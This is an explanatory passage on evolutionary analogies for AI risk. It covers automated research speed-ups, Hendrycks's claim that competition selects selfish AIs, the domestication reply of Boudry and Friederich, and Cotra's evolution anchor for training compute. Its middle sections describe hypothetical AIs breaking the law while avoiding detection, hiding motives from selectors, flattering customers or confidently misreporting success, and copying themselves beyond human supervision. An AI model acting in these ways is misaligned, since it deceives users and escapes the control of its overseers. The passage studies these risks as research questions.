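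He is also fairly optimistic that alignment methods would keep working. He lists eight of them alongside eleven recent advances in capability, such as better rules for balancing model size and data, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any of the methods and any of the advances. He worries more about AIs that choose their own training data, since data shapes a model's values more than its architecture does. Mowshowitz replies that a method's success on models of similar ability is weak evidence that it will work on much more capable ones, which were the subject of Soares's warning.

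Mowshowitz also finds Pope's two routes very similar to culture. An AI that helps train its successor resembles a person who works out how to teach other people, and many fast copies of a human-level researcher might speed up the field by orders of magnitude. How much they would speed it up depends on what is left for people to do. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest goes at its old pace, the overall speed-up is

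1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With AI that works 100 times as fast as people:

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from the last tenth of the work, which makes Mowshowitz's large speed-up possible and makes modest gains in the early stages weak evidence against it. Waiting for computing time is part of the slow work, so generating ideas faster would not by itself speed up a laboratory whose experiments already use all its chips.

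The automated research of 2026 is an early version of Pope's first route. Anthropic's agents soon beat the methods human researchers had proposed. They had all of Byrnes's ingredients in a narrow form, because benchmarks selected among their ideas and a shared forum preserved the results. People still chose the problems and the scoring rules. So far this looks more like the gradual, observable process Pope expected than like a sharp left turn. But these experiments did not measure how much the whole field sped up, and they relied on tasks that a computer could grade in hours.

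The evidence on Pope's second route is harder to interpret, because he and Byrnes disagree about what limits it. Pope expects AIs to need new experimental data to get far in a new field. Byrnes replies that some scientists make much more progress than others from the same amount of data, and that published papers contain a lot of poorly analysed data. If Byrnes is right, counting an AI's experiments would underestimate how far it could get. An AI that made a substantial discovery from old data alone would support his view, provided the discovery wasn't already implicit in something people had written.

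### Whether competition would breed selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he predicts that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if no developer wants that and some build altruistic ones.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The paper calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of people, whatever the AI intends. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs is selfish in this sense, because people lose some control over what is inside their systems. This definition makes the forecast of selfish AIs more likely to come true but less alarming.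 A system can gain influence by being useful, which doesn't show that it would disregard human interests when they conflicted with its own.

Hendrycks gives a more specific mechanism in a story about companies. One tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and rivals will be tempted to copy it. In the story, people also check their AIs less as months go by without a mistake, and give them bank accounts, broader goals and authority over staff.

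The speed of such a process depends on how often one generation replaces another. Suppose the less scrupulous systems start with 1% of the market and their share grows 5% relative to their rivals' share in each generation. They would overtake their rivals after about 94 generations, which would take more than 23 years with a new model every three months, but only about three months if AIs revised themselves every day. Hendrycks imagines many generations passing within minutes. Selection could also work against selfishness. If regulators or customers removed more than about 4.8% of the less scrupulous systems in each generation, those systems would lose their advantage.

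That possibility is central to *The Selfish Machine*, a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Hendrycks bases his conclusion about selfishness on animals whose survival nobody planned. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

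Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to a domesticated species. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, even house cats are a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates, but AI so far is a much clearer one. GPT-5 exists because engineers decided to build it and a company decided to release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly altered copies of itself and competed with other models in the wild. Developers also borrow methods from one another and redesign whole systems at once, so AI's lines of descent are much less distinct than those of most animals.

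Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the selectors want. A developer who rejects models for deceiving users selects against one of the traits that Hendrycks fears. OpenAI tried to do this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### When the comparison with domestication would fail

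Companies that want safe systems might still produce dangerous ones because their rivals are cutting corners. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite economic competition. Passengers avoided airlines they didn't trust, regulators set standards, and accidents could be ruinous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

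Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. A reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed without any knowledge of genes, though they mention that breeders' experiments could go wrong, as when potato varieties became poisonous. Poisonous potatoes are easy to notice, but some harms from AI may not be, and selection works only on differences that the selectors can detect. A buyer can see that an AI has raised sales, but may not see that it did so by misleading customers.

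Darwin described a case between natural selection and planned breeding that may fit competition among AI companies better than either. In this case, which he called unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Similarly, customers who each pick the assistant that seems most helpful may together select for flattery or for confident reports of success, although none of them asked for either. This wouldn't be the blind selection that Boudry and Friederich have in mind, because people would still control which systems survived, but their control wouldn't guarantee the results they wanted.

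An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI can only hide selfish motives it already has, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but training might produce such motives in a single model, without competition between products. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes that arise this way.

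The comparison would fail outright if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Copying alone would not make them evolve. Most computer viruses, for example, spread without evolving because they copy themselves exactly. The AIs' copies would also have to vary in ways that affected their success and that later copies inherited. Boudry and Friederich say that if all this happened over many generations, they would expect the results Hendrycks describes. They can't rule out an accidental release, or somebody deliberately setting up a contest in which AIs fight for survival.

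The Darwin Gödel Machine removes only part of this barrier. Its agents rewrite their own code, but people still set the tests and rules they work under. If agents could also obtain their own computing power and decide which versions to run, people would no longer control reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. That would weaken the prediction that AIs become selfish as animals did. Such planning offers people little protection, though, because the AIs would choose by their own criteria.

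### Evolution as an estimate of difficulty

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when AI would transform the world. Her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. She used several biological reference points, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of such a transformation.

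Cotra's largest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed by animal nervous systems from the first neurons to human beings. She multiplied about 10^16 seconds by about 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second and got 10^41 operations. The idea is that if evolution found intelligence with that much computation, developers who used as much should be able to find it too. She expected better methods to reduce the requirement to about 10^36 operations by the end of the century.

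Cotra didn't think AI would need this much computation. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, she put 65% of her weight on three anchors based on neural networks. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way of setting limits on a forecast. The evolution anchor is useful mainly as an upper limit, so the main test is whether AI could need more computation than it estimates.

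Cotra's figure can be checked against estimates based on energy use. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* converts the energy that animals consumed into operations at the human body's rate and gets an upper limit of 2 × 10^40. A similar calculation from the energy used by brains gives 6 × 10^40. Both are below Cotra's figure, but close to it for estimates of this kind.

But evolution required an environment as well as nervous systems. Food, weather, predators and rivals tested each animal, and developers would have to simulate some of these or replace them with something else. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* argues that this extra computation makes the anchor unsafe as an upper limit. An Atari game takes very little compute to simulate, but an environment rich enough to reward general intelligence might take more than the brains inside it.

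### The problem of looking back from success

The anchor could also be too low if evolution produced intelligence by luck. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) describes the problem. Only intelligent beings can ask whether intelligence evolved on their planet, so they will always find that it did, however unlikely that was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

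Suppose intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets like Earth, and there are enough planets for it to evolve somewhere even if p is tiny. Whether p is one in two or one in a billion, every observer looks back on a history in which evolution succeeded. If the probability of that observation is 1 in both cases, making it doesn't favour either. Yet the difference matters a great deal to a developer. If each attempt costs 10^41 operations and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of repeating the search until it succeeds is

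10^41 / p

With p at one in two, that is 2 × 10^41. With p at one in a billion, it is 10^50.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is neutral between the two. Some hold that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. If the number of planets is the same either way, 500 million times as many would have intelligent life when p is one in two, so our existence would strongly support the higher value. Critics reply that the same principle would let someone conclude, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous and full of observers.

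Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that we wouldn't necessarily see just because we exist. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems, and their lineages separated from ours long before any of the three had a large brain. Humans could have evolved even if these animals had not become intelligent. Complex learning appeared several times, which suggests that it isn't extraordinarily hard to reach from a simple nervous system. They concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument largely survives.

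This evidence doesn't show how much luck earlier steps such as the origin of life required, but AI developers don't need to repeat those. It also doesn't show how much luck was involved in the last step, from the abilities of a crow or an ape to human language and science, which seems to have happened only once on Earth. Developers do have to reach that level. That step may have required a great deal of luck, because however unlikely it was, we could only exist to study it where it had succeeded.

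### How far current training is from the anchor

The largest published estimates of the computation used to train a single model, such as Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, are about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies rarely disclose these figures, so newer models may have used more.

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| A brain over 20 years, at 10^15 operations a second | 6 × 10^23 |
| Largest published training estimates | 5 × 10^26 |
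| Cotra's evolution anchor after expected improvements | 10^36 |
| Upper limit from animals' energy consumption | 2 × 10^40 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor in 2020 | 10^41 |

If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the largest training runs have used several hundred times more computation than a person's brain does in its first 20 years. The evolution anchor is still 200 trillion times larger than those runs. If training computation grew fourfold every year, closing that gap would take about 24 years.

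Systems trained at roughly this scale can hold conversations, write software and help settle open mathematical problems. Developers who can use gradient descent and human text evidently don't need anywhere near 10^41 operations to produce these abilities. This is consistent with the evolution anchor as an upper limit, but a forecast that treated the anchor as the expected compute requirement for such abilities would have been far too pessimistic.

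We can't use the same systems to judge how much evolution depended on luck to produce intelligence, because they did not repeat its search. They learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and whose culture had accumulated for thousands of years. The 5 × 10^26 operations don't include any of that earlier biological and cultural evolution. To estimate how much computation it would take to find intelligence without it, researchers would have to train systems without human data, in environments that didn't already contain the answers.

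Success at this scale also does not show that the remaining abilities will take little computation to develop. If Byrnes is right that current models lack a kind of learning that people have, more computation spent on the same methods might not supply it. The missing piece could be a short algorithm that somebody finds next year, or one that would take a long search to find. Cotra's figure was meant as an upper bound on the computation needed for that search, but it holds only if developers can provide a suitable environment and evolution did not depend on a rare stroke of luck.
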